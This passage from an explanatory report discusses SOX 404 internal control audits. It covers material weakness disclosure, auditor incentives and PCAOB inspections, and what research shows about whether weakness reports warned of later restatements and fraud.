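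The definition of a significant deficiency changed more. Under No. 2, the possible misstatement only had to be "more than inconsequential," meaning a reasonable person could not dismiss it as clearly immaterial. Calder's possible $1 million error would probably have met that test. Today the auditor decides whether the deficiency deserves the attention of those who oversee financial reporting. This gives her more freedom and makes it harder to show that she was wrong.

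The PCAOB also shortened the list of warning signs. No. 2 had eight "strong indicators," and the auditor had to treat each as at least a significant deficiency. The four that the PCAOB dropped were:

- an ineffective internal audit or risk assessment function, at a company that needs one;
- an ineffective compliance function, at a complex company in a highly regulated industry;
- significant deficiencies that remain uncorrected after a reasonable time;
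- an ineffective control environment.

An auditor can still consider all of these. But uncorrected deficiencies were useful to list, because when managers ignore a written warning for two years, that is good evidence they don't take controls seriously.

### What becomes public

A company must disclose every material weakness that exists at year-end. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2004) explains that managers cannot qualify their conclusion by saying that controls are effective except for certain problems. The auditor's adverse opinion must also identify the weakness and state whether it affected the opinion on the financial statements.

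A company can keep significant deficiencies private, with two main exceptions. If several of them together amount to a material weakness, the company must disclose the weakness and describe the individual deficiencies if readers need that information to understand it. If the company materially changes its controls in response to a significant deficiency, it must disclose the change.

The auditor may not report that she found no significant deficiencies, because the audit is not designed to find all of them. Investors therefore can't tell from a clean opinion how many significant deficiencies the company has, if any.

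### Weaknesses fixed before year-end

The opinion on controls covers only the last day of the fiscal year, so Calder can still get a clean opinion if its reconciliations lapsed from April to August and a new accountant did them properly from September on. Managers can also report that the controls are effective. If the auditor identified the earlier material weakness during her audit, she must still tell the audit committee.

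Investors may learn about the repair from a quarterly report, because companies must disclose any change during the quarter that materially affected their controls. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4* relies on this rule when it states that investors will learn promptly that a company has fixed a material weakness. This is somewhat optimistic, because Calder might report only that it had hired an accountant and resumed its monthly reconciliations. Companies must also disclose material changes unrelated to a weakness, such as new accounting software, according to the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007). A reader may therefore not be able to tell a repair from a routine improvement.

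Executives will find it harder to keep a material weakness quiet if they have identified it by the time a quarterly report is due. They must report their conclusions about the company's controls every quarter, and Ge and McVay note that executives who know of a material weakness cannot call the controls effective. But if nobody assesses how severe Calder's lapse was until after the repair, the company may never publicly call it a material weakness.

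The year-end rule gives companies a good reason to fix problems early. If a company repairs a material weakness in January, the opinion for December 31 is still adverse. Managers may describe the repair in the annual report, but the auditor must decline to give an opinion on that description.

### Missed weaknesses and common ones

In *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka studied confidential PCAOB inspection data and found that weaknesses go unreported partly because auditors fail to detect relevant controls. Some material weaknesses are therefore never assessed for severity. Their results suggest that auditors' incentives and lack of expertise both contribute.

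A lack of accounting resources, including capable accountants, caused most of the material weaknesses that companies disclosed before the first control audits. Ge and McVay examined 261 companies that disclosed material weaknesses between August 2002 and November 2004, and counted 493 separate deficiencies. The largest group concerned particular accounts, especially customer debts, inventory, income taxes and derivatives, and the next largest concerned staff and training. These companies tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others.

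Staffing was still the most common problem in fiscal 2021, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022). A lack of trained accounting staff appeared in 48.7% of adverse auditor reports and 71.5% of adverse management reports. The second most common problem was information technology in the auditors' reports and, in management's, segregation of duties, which is partly a staffing problem.

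Among accounting topics, revenue appeared in 20.8% of the adverse auditor reports, taxes in 13.2% and inventory in 12.7%. Taxes had appeared slightly more often than revenue from 2004 to 2011, according to Accounting Today's *Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls a Decade after Sarbanes Oxley*.

These lists depend on how companies and auditors describe their problems. Managers may be more comfortable reporting that they need another accountant than that the chief executive overrides controls, so the figures could overstate the role of staffing.

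### The temptation to grade down

If Calder's auditor calls a failure a significant deficiency instead of a material weakness, a public adverse opinion becomes a private letter. Managers have good reasons to want the lower grade. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, review research that links disclosed weaknesses to falls in share prices and higher borrowing costs. (An adverse opinion on controls does not by itself stop a company from using the SEC's simplified forms for selling shares.)

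Auditors have similar reasons, because clients are more likely to dismiss an auditor that gives them an adverse opinion. Cowle and Rowe found that other clients also react. For each additional adverse opinion that an audit office issued, its number of clients grew by 2.2% less over the next year and its fees by 6.1% less. They excluded clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion, so those departures do not explain the result. The effect was stronger when the client was larger or the weakness more severe.

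Cowle and Rowe interpret this as a market penalty for criticizing clients. They also found that the offices' remaining clients became less risky, which fits their view that risky companies avoid strict auditors. But it also fits a more innocent explanation, that strict offices turn risky companies away.

Issuing an adverse opinion seems to hurt individual partners too. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025) found in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* that audit firms were more likely to reassign partners who had issued an adverse opinion the year before, and that these partners then had lower fees and less prestigious clients. According to Thomson Reuters' *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners*, which describes the same research, the consequences were greatest when the opinion was likely to be more subjective and the client was more important. This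 is worrying because subjective cases are also the easiest to classify as less severe. A shortage of accountants, for example, has no obvious dollar value to compare with materiality.

The law provides some restraint. Executives who willfully certify a report that they know does not meet the law's requirements can face fines of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. The SEC can also punish people for how they classify a control failure, as it did at Magnum Hunter. The SEC (2016) announced that the company had agreed to pay $250,000, subject to bankruptcy court approval. Its former finance chief agreed to pay $25,000 and the consultant $15,000. The former accounting chief and the audit partner accepted suspensions from practicing before the SEC as accountants, with the right to apply for reinstatement after a year. None of them admitted or denied the findings. These penalties are modest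 compared with what a large audit client is worth to a partner, though a suspension can badly damage an accountant's career.

PCAOB inspections may be a stronger restraint than SEC enforcement because they reach many more audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* examined inspection reports for fiscal years 2010 to 2013, when inspectors were paying particular attention to control audits. After inspectors found more faults in a firm's control audits, the firm issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts contained misstatements. This suggests that some auditors had been too lenient, and that criticism from inspectors can partly offset pressure from clients.

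## What can a clean opinion on controls miss?

A company with a clean opinion on its controls can still have a serious control failure. The failure may have little to do with the accounts, which puts it outside ICFR. Senior managers may override controls that normally work, or employees may collude to defeat them. The auditor may also have missed a material weakness through poor work. Stricter auditing would help with missed weaknesses, and somewhat with override and collusion, but not with problems the auditor has no duty to examine.

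### Problems outside the accounts

ICFR excludes most of a company's controls over how it treats customers, protects data, obeys the law and manages business risk. Failures in these areas can cost shareholders far more than an accounting error.

Wells Fargo is the best-known example. Its auditor, KPMG, gave clean opinions on its controls throughout the period when employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened deposit and credit card accounts that customers hadn't asked for. By September 2016, when regulators fined the bank $185 million, it had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice. It later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might be unauthorized.

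KPMG told a group of senators that the misconduct had not involved any key control over financial reporting, and that the sums were too small to matter to the accounts. KPMG was clearly right about the sums known at the time. The bank's first review found about $2.6 million in fees to refund. A common starting point for materiality is 5% of annual pre-tax income, which for the bank was more than $1 billion.

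KPMG's point about key controls is more debatable. An auditor must evaluate the control environment, and COSO's principles cover ethical values and how companies hold staff accountable. If thousands of employees fake accounts to meet sales targets, the auditor has reason to ask whether the people who keep the books are under similar pressure. But to give an adverse opinion, she would also need to show a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

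In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle with the Justice Department and the SEC. The SEC alleged that the bank had misled investors about its success in selling several products to each customer. The bank published its figure for products per customer outside its audited accounts, so neither of KPMG's opinions covered it.

KPMG also audited Silicon Valley Bank. It signed clean opinions on the accounts and the controls on February 24, 2023, and regulators closed the bank two weeks later. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at roughly their cost if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. Silicon Valley Bank carried about $91 billion of bonds this way, and their market value was about $76 billion. The $15 billion difference nearly equaled the bank's equity of about $16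 billion.

Anyone could find both figures in the accounts. The clean opinion on controls gave investors reasonable assurance that, as of December 31, 2022, the bank's procedures were good enough to produce such figures correctly. It did not cover whether buying the bonds had been wise, or whether depositors might suddenly withdraw their money. Most of the deposits were above the federal insurance limit, and on March 9 customers withdrew $42 billion.

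Critics of the audit have a better argument about the bank's ability to hold the bonds. The accounts were based on the assumption that it could, so ICFR included the controls over that assumption. Deposits had already fallen by about $16 billion during 2022, and a bank that keeps losing deposits may have to sell its bonds early. But even a flawless audit of those controls would not have been an opinion on the bank's strategy.

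### Are cybersecurity controls accounting controls?

In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network management software. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. One claim relied on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act's duty to maintain internal accounting controls, including controls over access to assets. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' software and networks were among its most important assets, so its poor cybersecurity broke the law.

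On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the SEC's internal accounting controls claim against SolarWinds, along with most of the case. According to Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024), this was the first time a federal court could evaluate the theory. The SEC had used a similar theory a month earlier against the printing company R.R. Donnelley, which settled, so no judge ruled on it. Engelmayer read "accounting" as limiting the kind of controls the law covers, since the surrounding text is about recording transactions and preparing financial statements. He let the SEC continue with fraud claims about a security statement SolarWinds had published on its website.

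In July 2025 the parties told the judge they had agreed in principle to settle, but they never completed the settlement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In November the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims. SolarWinds and Brown gave up only their right to sue the government over the litigation. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so another judge could disagree with it.

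Some cybersecurity controls are clearly part of ICFR. If an outsider could break into the accounting software of Calder Pumps, the invented company, and change sales figures, the auditor would treat the weakness as a fault in the IT general controls. If the outsider could only steal designs for a new pump, the weakness would normally be outside her audit, even if the theft ruined the company.

### Override and collusion

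Controls mostly depend on people checking each other's work. They stop working when those people collude, or when someone senior enough tells them not to check.

Suppose Calder's chief executive tells the group controller on December 31 to record a $6 million sale that never happened. The controller records it with a written explanation, and the chief financial officer, who is in on the plan, approves the entry. Two people have looked at it, as the rules require, so the auditor may find the approval in her sample and conclude that the control worked. Her sample is good evidence of how Calder handles ordinary entries, but weak evidence about this one.

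Junior employees can also defeat controls by colluding. A payments clerk and the colleague who approves her payments can invent a supplier and share the money paid to it. If a friend at another company confirms the false invoices, the auditor's outside evidence is false too.

The Treadway Commission found that top managers committed most of the frauds it studied, and this did not change much after 2002. In a study for COSO, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) examined 347 cases of alleged accounting fraud from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive or chief financial officer in 89% of them. The period includes several years before control audits began, so the study doesn't show whether the audits reduced fraud.

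Auditors therefore don't rely only on controls. Under the PCAOB's fraud standard, an auditor of the accounts must examine accounting entries for signs of manipulation, look for bias in managers' estimates, and check whether large unusual transactions have a business purpose. At Calder, the auditor might search for sales recorded in the last days of December and ask the customers to confirm them. Such tests can catch an override that a test of controls would miss. An independent audit committee and a staff hotline also help, because they give the controller somewhere to report the chief executive's request.

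### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Investors rarely find out whether an auditor did the work properly, because audit files are confidential, but PCAOB inspectors can read them. Every year they inspect the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and they inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2024 they inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

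Inspectors choose a few areas of each audit, such as revenue or inventory, then read the files on them and interview the audit team. If they still see a fault after discussing it with the firm, they send a written comment, and the firm can reply. The most serious findings, in which the firm signed its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both without enough evidence, go into Part I.A of the public report. Other breaches of the standards go into Part I.B, and breaches of the independence rules go into Part I.C.

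PCAOB inspection reports identify companies only by letters, such as "Issuer A," so investors can't tell whether a finding concerns a company they own. The PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret unless the firm fails to correct them within 12 months. In 2024 it decided whether firms had made such corrections for 101 inspection reports, and in about a third of them the firm had failed to correct at least one problem. Testing controls was among the areas where firms most often failed to correct problems.

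Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky. At Deloitte and KPMG in 2025, they chose 48 of 64 audits at each firm by risk and 12 at random, while a special team looking at particular topics chose the other four. Selecting by risk makes sense for a regulator with limited staff that wants to find and deter faults, but it means the share of inspected audits with serious faults is not an estimate of the share among all audits.

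In 2024 the PCAOB expected serious findings in 37% of the audits it had chosen by risk and 19% of those it had chosen at random, but a year earlier the figures were nearly equal, at 40% and 39%. In 2025 all the serious findings at Deloitte and KPMG came from audits chosen by risk, and none from the 24 chosen at random. However, zero failures in 24 tests is still consistent with a true rate of about 9%, by the formula used earlier for Calder's invoices.

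Inspectors also review only part of each audit, so they can miss faults elsewhere in it.

### How many control audits are deficient?

In December 2012 the PCAOB published a report on control audits that its inspectors had reviewed in 2010 at eight large US firms. In 46 of 309 audits, or 15%, the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on controls. The rate rose to 22% in the 2011 inspections. In 39 of the 46 audits, the firm also had too little evidence for its opinion on the accounts, often because it had relied on controls it had not tested well enough. The causes the PCAOB suggested included heavy workloads, poor training and misuse of the top-down approach.

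In October 2013 the PCAOB's staff issued a practice alert on how to avoid the most common faults. One was poor testing of *management review controls*, in which a manager looks over figures and asks about anything odd. Suppose Calder's chief financial officer signs a monthly comparison of profit with the budget. His signature shows that he received the report, but the auditor has to find out what he looked for, which differences he followed up, and whether the figures in the report were complete.

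The alert dealt with seven topics, including risk assessment, the choice of controls, and the grading of deficiencies. The PCAOB's list of common faults in 2024 covers all seven, and the most frequent fault was still in the testing of review controls.

The 2025 reports on individual firms do not give a separate total for control audits, but the cases they describe imply the following figures for two of them:

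| Inspection year | Firms | Control audits with serious faults |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Eight large firms | 46 of 309 (15%) |
| 2011 | Eight large firms | 22% |
| 2025 | KPMG | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| 2025 | Deloitte | 2 of 57 (4%) |

The PCAOB warns against comparing years or firms, because inspectors look at a different mix of audits each time. The individual cases are more informative. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), one client was a lender whose staff were supposed to check the risk ratings of a sample of its loans every year. They had not finished that year's checks, and KPMG did not take this into account when it tested the control. At another client, KPMG tested no controls over whether certain inventory existed. In five of 61 audits, KPMG told the audit committee in writing that it had found no significant deficiencies, which auditors are not allowed to do.

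One case in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how a poor control audit can weaken the audit of the accounts. Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of a client's business units used to record sales. It still relied on controls when deciding how many sales to check directly, and its sample was too small.

A serious finding does not mean that the accounts were wrong, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that the findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. In 2025 the PCAOB reported no case at KPMG or Deloitte in which a finding led the client to restate its accounts or the firm to withdraw or revise its opinion on controls. This record is somewhat reassuring about the accounts but less so about the opinions, because an auditor who guesses correctly still gives investors less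 assurance than they paid for. The PCAOB also notes that inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, since they see the auditor's files and not the company's books.

### Better audits or more paperwork?

DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that audit firms issued more adverse opinions and charged higher fees after inspectors criticized their control audits. They conclude that inspections made firms do more work and improved the audits. The extra adverse opinions issued to clients with misstated accounts support this conclusion, because those opinions were probably correct. Higher fees are weaker evidence, since a firm would also charge more if it only spent extra hours writing up the same tests.

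Audit firms and their clients have long complained that inspections encourage this kind of documentation. Cunningham told Congress in 2025 that companies now tend to design controls to be easy to audit rather than effective. He said practitioners report spending so much time on controls that they have less left for difficult accounting judgments, and that partners often have to answer inspectors' questions about last year's audit while closing this year's.

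The complaint has some basis. Inspectors see what the auditor wrote down, and under PCAOB standards an oral explanation afterwards cannot prove that she did a test. In three of KPMG's 2025 cases, the firm did not evaluate the specific steps that a reviewer at the client had taken. An outsider can't easily tell whether an auditor in such a case never asked about those steps, or asked and kept poor notes. But better notes would not have fixed an audit that had no tests of whether inventory exists.

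### The client pays the auditor

The company that receives the opinion also pays for it, so an auditor who gives an adverse opinion risks losing business. The 2002 Act reduced this conflict of interest but didn't remove it. Under the Act, the audit committee, not management, hires the auditor, the lead partner must be replaced after five years, and the firm cannot sell the client most kinds of consulting.

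Firms break the detailed independence rules fairly often. Deloitte told inspectors that it had found 110 possible breaches at 67 clients in 12 months, or about 3% of its public company audits. These included 21 investments in audit clients that involved a member of an audit team. KPMG reported 19 at 17 clients. Deloitte is not necessarily worse, because a firm that looks harder will find more. Both firms decided that none of these breaches had affected their objectivity, but an outsider would prefer that someone else make that judgment.

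In two other audits, inspectors found that Deloitte's clients appeared to owe it old or large unpaid fees. An auditor who is owed fees may need the client to do well in order to collect them. Every auditor has a milder version of this interest, because she hopes the client will hire her again next year. Inspections matter partly because they give a firm that already fears losing the client a reason to fear being too lenient.

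### The PCAOB since 2025

The PCAOB has lost some of its independence and resources since 2025. That year, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

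PCAOB enforcement fell sharply after Erica Williams left as chair in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases about audits that year before she left and five after. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties in those cases came under Williams. Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026.

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the 2025 inspection results for the six largest firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates of serious findings, which cover all inspected audits and not just audits of controls:

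| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A skeptical article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that the trend of earlier years would have given the four largest firms a combined rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, rather than the actual 8%. It also notes that the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports on the same day in 2025, but spread them over nine weeks in 2026. A firm can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one. The article suggests that challenges may have removed some findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

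The table partly supports each side. Rates were already falling in 2024 under the previous board, and in 2025 they also fell sharply at BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence than the four largest firms. This makes special treatment of the biggest firms a less likely explanation, but inspectors could still have become more lenient with everyone. The PCAOB published a staff analysis of why audits had improved with its 2024 results, and the blog found no equivalent for 2025.

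The PCAOB has also narrowed its new quality control standard, QC 1000, which covers how audit firms train and supervise their staff and check their own work. The SEC approved the original version in September 2024, to take effect in December 2025. The PCAOB then postponed it by a year. Reuters reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms (cited in Lynn, 2026, *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*).

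The original standard required the largest firms to have an outsider evaluate their quality control. In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping this requirement, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported, and it adopted the change in September. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (2026), one participant in the adoption meeting said the case for removing the requirement was not obvious, especially for firms with more than 500 public clients. The PCAOB also exempted firms that do no audits under its standards, let each firm choose the date of its annual evaluation, and cut the required record retention period from seven years to five. The SEC approved these changes in November.

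Audit firms will therefore assess their own quality control without a separate outside opinion, much as small public companies assess their own ICFR. The PCAOB will still inspect the firms, but Logothetis said in the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finalizes simplified quality control amendments* that he wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality control systems. Inspectors could then find a fault that affects hundreds of audits. But if they review fewer individual audits as a result, they will have less direct evidence of whether those systems work.

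## Did material weakness reports warn of later restatements?

An adverse opinion on controls is most useful to investors if it comes before anyone knows that the accounts are wrong. Researchers found that only about a third of companies that restated their accounts because of weak controls had reported a material weakness beforehand. Other researchers started with companies that reported a weakness and counted how many later restated or were found to have committed fraud. The reports did better on this second test, though most of these companies neither restated nor were found to have committed fraud.

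### How many restating companies had warned?

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, selected restating companies whose errors they could link to weak controls. Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied their original, incorrect accounts. The rest had wrongly reported that their controls were effective. The share reporting a weakness fell over time.

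They returned to the subject with a third author. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, examined 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives the counts:

| What the company reported | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A material weakness before the restatement | 134 | 20% |
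| A weakness only when it restated | 314 | 48% |
| No weakness at either time | 211 | 32% |

Counting only the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point raises the share that had warned from 20% to 30%. The 30% figure is probably fairer, because some of the other 211 companies may have had no material weakness to report. But if any of them had one and never admitted it, the true share is below 30%.

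The most recent large study, the Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, covers 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022. According to Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends*, 1,352 of these were "Big R" restatements, in which investors can no longer rely on the accounts already published. The other 4,441 were "little r" restatements, which correct errors that were immaterial to the earlier accounts but would materially distort the current year's accounts if left uncorrected.

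Cunningham quoted the study to Congress in 2025. Depending on the year, 8% to 26% of the control reports issued before a Big R restatement named at least one of the accounting issues behind it. In most years, 50% to 60% of the reports issued afterwards disclosed a material weakness. Cunningham treated these figures as a before-and-after comparison, which exaggerates how much more companies disclosed after restating, because the later figure includes reports of any material weakness, whether or not it related to the restatement. The figures also come from management's reports, many of which no auditor had checked.

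*What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (Center for Audit Quality, 2024) found that companies with reported material weaknesses were more likely to restate. Each year, managers reported ineffective controls at about 30% of restating companies, 45% of those with Big R restatements and 20% of companies that did not restate. (Mayer Brown's summary gives 70%, 55% and 80% as the shares with *ineffective* controls, but it must mean effective, since Audit Analytics found that only 23.7% of management reports were adverse in fiscal 2021.) Some weakness reports came after the restatement, so the gap overstates their value as warnings. Still, the Center's conclusion that weakness reports "are not predictive of restatements" goes further than its evidence. A report can be a useful warning without naming the account that later proves wrong. For example, if a company reports that it has too few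 trained accountants, investors have reason to be more careful with all of its figures.

### Companies that warned paid for it

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a history of reporting problems, had recently changed managers or auditors, or had an auditor who put in more work. Most of these results fit the incentives of companies and their managers. A company about to raise money has reason to avoid bad news, and a new finance chief can blame a weakness on their predecessor. Rice and Weber acknowledge that the result for large audit firms is harder to interpret, because auditors also influence which companies restate.

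The 2015 study asked what happened to companies after they restated. Those that had warned investors generally fared worse than those that had not:

- Class action lawsuits were 5% to 10% more likely.
- SEC enforcement was about 6% more likely, although Rice and colleagues call this evidence weaker.
- The chief executive or chief financial officer was 15% to 26% more likely to leave within a year.
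- A change of auditor was 6% to 9% more likely.

These comparisons account for the size and length of the misstatement and how far the share price fell. The pattern was the same in cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it, while those at a company that disclosed none still can, even though the law required the company to assess its controls.

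The study includes only companies that restated, so it doesn't prove that companies benefit from not disclosing weaknesses. When Calder's managers decide whether to disclose a weakness, they don't know whether a restatement will follow, and disclosing it may push them to fix the problem in time to avoid one. Companies that warned may also have had more blatant problems, which would have led to more lawsuits and dismissals anyway. But the study found no sign of an extra penalty for failing to report a weakness, which is a serious problem for a rule that depends on companies reporting against their own interests.

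Some failures to report weaknesses were not deliberate, since auditors can miss the relevant controls, as Aobdia and colleagues found. In a 2013 speech, SEC accounting official Brian Croteau suggested that management's own evaluations probably had faults similar to those inspectors were finding in control audits, and that there was therefore a risk of "unidentified material weaknesses" (reported in WilmerHale's *Highlights From Annual AICPA Conference*). Tougher penalties would help in these cases only if they made managers and auditors look more carefully for weaknesses.

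### How often did a warning come true?

In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2015), Donelson, Ege and McInnis collected 14,093 auditor opinions on controls for fiscal years 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse, and looked for accounting frauds that came to light within the next three years. They counted a fraud if it led to a settled class action or to an SEC or Justice Department case alleging intent. To exclude opinions prompted by a scandal, they required the control report to come at least a week before the fraud was revealed. The average gap was 526 days.

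The study then paired 1,406 of the adverse opinions with clean opinions at companies of similar size, profitability and complexity. Fraud emerged after 2.49% of the adverse opinions and 0.92% of the clean ones, making it 2.7 times as common after an adverse opinion. The gap is smaller without the matching, since the study's counts imply rates of about 2.4% after all adverse opinions and 1.5% after all clean ones. The matched comparison is more informative if, as seems likely, companies with weak controls tend to be small and small companies attract fewer lawsuits.

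Of the 127 frauds in the study, 36 (28%) came to light after an adverse opinion. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), a press release for the published version, also states that fraud followed about 8.5% of adverse opinions. That figure is wrong because it divides all 127 frauds by the number of adverse opinions, including the 91 frauds that did not follow an adverse opinion.

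Weaknesses in company-wide controls, such as a shortage of competent accountants or doubts about the integrity of senior managers, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to a single account or process did not. In 27 cases the fraud was already under way when the auditor gave the adverse opinion, and the auditor had named a weakness in the area of the fraud in only five of them. The Center for Audit Quality's test of whether a report identified the right accounting issue would therefore miss most of these warnings.

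Another possible explanation is that the weakness reports attracted investigators, who then found frauds that would have stayed hidden elsewhere. Donelson and colleagues found that only three of the 36 legal complaints mentioned the weakness. They also calculated a score that estimates the risk of misstatement from signs such as unusual sales growth and doesn't depend on whether anyone has investigated. It averaged 1.41 at the companies with weaknesses and 0.60 at the matched companies. Both findings make this explanation less likely, though lawyers may not list everything that led them to a case.

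In 18 of the 35 fraud cases in the matched sample, the company received a clean opinion on its controls after the adverse one and before the fraud came out. Donelson and colleagues suggest that managers may sometimes have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the underlying weakness.

Similar evidence exists for restatements in general. Donelson and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Feng and Li, which found that companies with material weaknesses restated more than twice as often as others, even excluding cases where the restatement had probably prompted the weakness report.

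A warning system can miss most restatements, and be wrong most of the time, and still contain useful information. Consider 1,000 invented companies. Suppose that 3% of them have a Big R restatement in a year, which is about the average rate for 2005 to 2024 in the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025). Suppose also that 6% have an adverse opinion and that 20% of the restating companies had warned:

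| | Restate | Do not restate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse opinion | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Clean opinion | 24 | 916 | 940 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 30 restatements, 24 come from companies with clean opinions, and 54 of the 60 companies with adverse opinions never restate. Yet a company with an adverse opinion has a 10% chance of restating, about four times the 2.6% chance for a company with a clean one. The result is only an illustration, because the inputs come from different periods and groups of companies. An investor with shares in many companies could make good use of such a signal, but someone who owns shares in only one company and relies on its clean opinion gets much less protection.

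### What samples of restating companies leave out

Studies that start from restatements leave out the companies that benefited most from a warning. Suppose a company reports that nobody is reconciling its subsidiaries' balances, then hires an accountant and fixes the problem before any material error reaches the published accounts. It won't be in the sample because it never had to restate.

Repairs made before a restatement is needed could make warnings look much rarer than they were. Suppose 100 companies have serious weaknesses and 60 report them. If 50 of those 60 make repairs in time and the other 50 companies all restate, a researcher will find that only 10 of the 50 restating companies, or 20%, had warned, even though the true reporting rate was 60%. Repairs are common enough to make this a real concern. Cunningham cites a study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses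 through 2006, in which 59% corrected them within a year and 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. Nobody knows how many of those repairs prevented a restatement.

Cunningham also told Congress that most companies don't disclose material weaknesses until after they restate. Rice and Weber's result applies only to companies that restated because of weak controls, and they warn that it may not hold for weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

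Hindsight is another problem, because a company that has just restated will find it hard to argue that its controls were effective. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* studied 56 companies that amended their first control reports to admit weaknesses they had originally left out. Some such admissions probably describe failures that a careful auditor should have seen earlier, but others may describe controls that looked adequate until the error came to light. If many of the 314 companies in the 2015 study had controls of the latter kind, the 30% figure makes the original reports look worse than they were.

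The restatements of 2021 show how this can happen. That April, the SEC's staff issued a statement on how special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which raise money from investors to buy a private business, should account for certain warrants. The statement led to 1,155 restatements, which the Center for Audit Quality left out of its totals. Because so many companies made the same error, it is more likely that most of them and their auditors had read the accounting rules the same way than that each company had neglected its own controls.

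The studies that start from adverse opinions also have gaps. If an auditor finds a weakness and corrects the resulting error before publication, the company has no reason to restate, so the warning looks like a false alarm even though the weakness was real. A warning also looks like a false alarm if nobody discovers the company's errors. If a company with undiscovered errors reported no weakness, its report looks correct.

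### Did fewer warnings mean better controls?

Restatements surged while companies were preparing for the first control audits. Hamilton (2008) summarizes a US Treasury study that counted 1,156 restatements from 2003 to 2005 among the roughly 3,700 larger companies required to have these audits. Some of the surge may have been a benefit of Section 404, if companies found old errors as they examined their controls. But of the 349 larger companies that restated in 2004, only 137 (39%) reported ineffective controls.

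The number of adverse auditor opinions then fell for five years and later partly recovered, according to Audit Analytics:

| Fiscal year | Adverse auditor opinions | Share of all auditor opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 492 | 12.6% |
| 2010 | 141 | 3.5% |
| 2016 | 247 | 6.7% |
| 2017 | 190 | 5.2% |
| 2018 | 243 | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 227 | 6.3% |

Better controls probably explain part of the fall to 2010. But Rice and Weber found that the share of restating companies that had reported material weaknesses beforehand was also falling, which suggests that companies and auditors were reporting fewer of the weaknesses that remained. The later rise also suggests underreporting, because it followed the kind of criticism from inspectors that DeFond and Lennox linked to more adverse opinions.

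Restatements continued to fall after 2013. The Journal of Accountancy's *Financial restatements drop, a good sign for reporting quality* reports 858 in 2013 and 402 in 2022, using the Center for Audit Quality's figures. Big R restatements, the more serious kind, rose from 28% to 38% of the total over that period, so their number fell less sharply, from about 240 to about 150. Audit Analytics, which counts somewhat differently, found 430 restatements of all kinds in 2023 and 479 in 2024.

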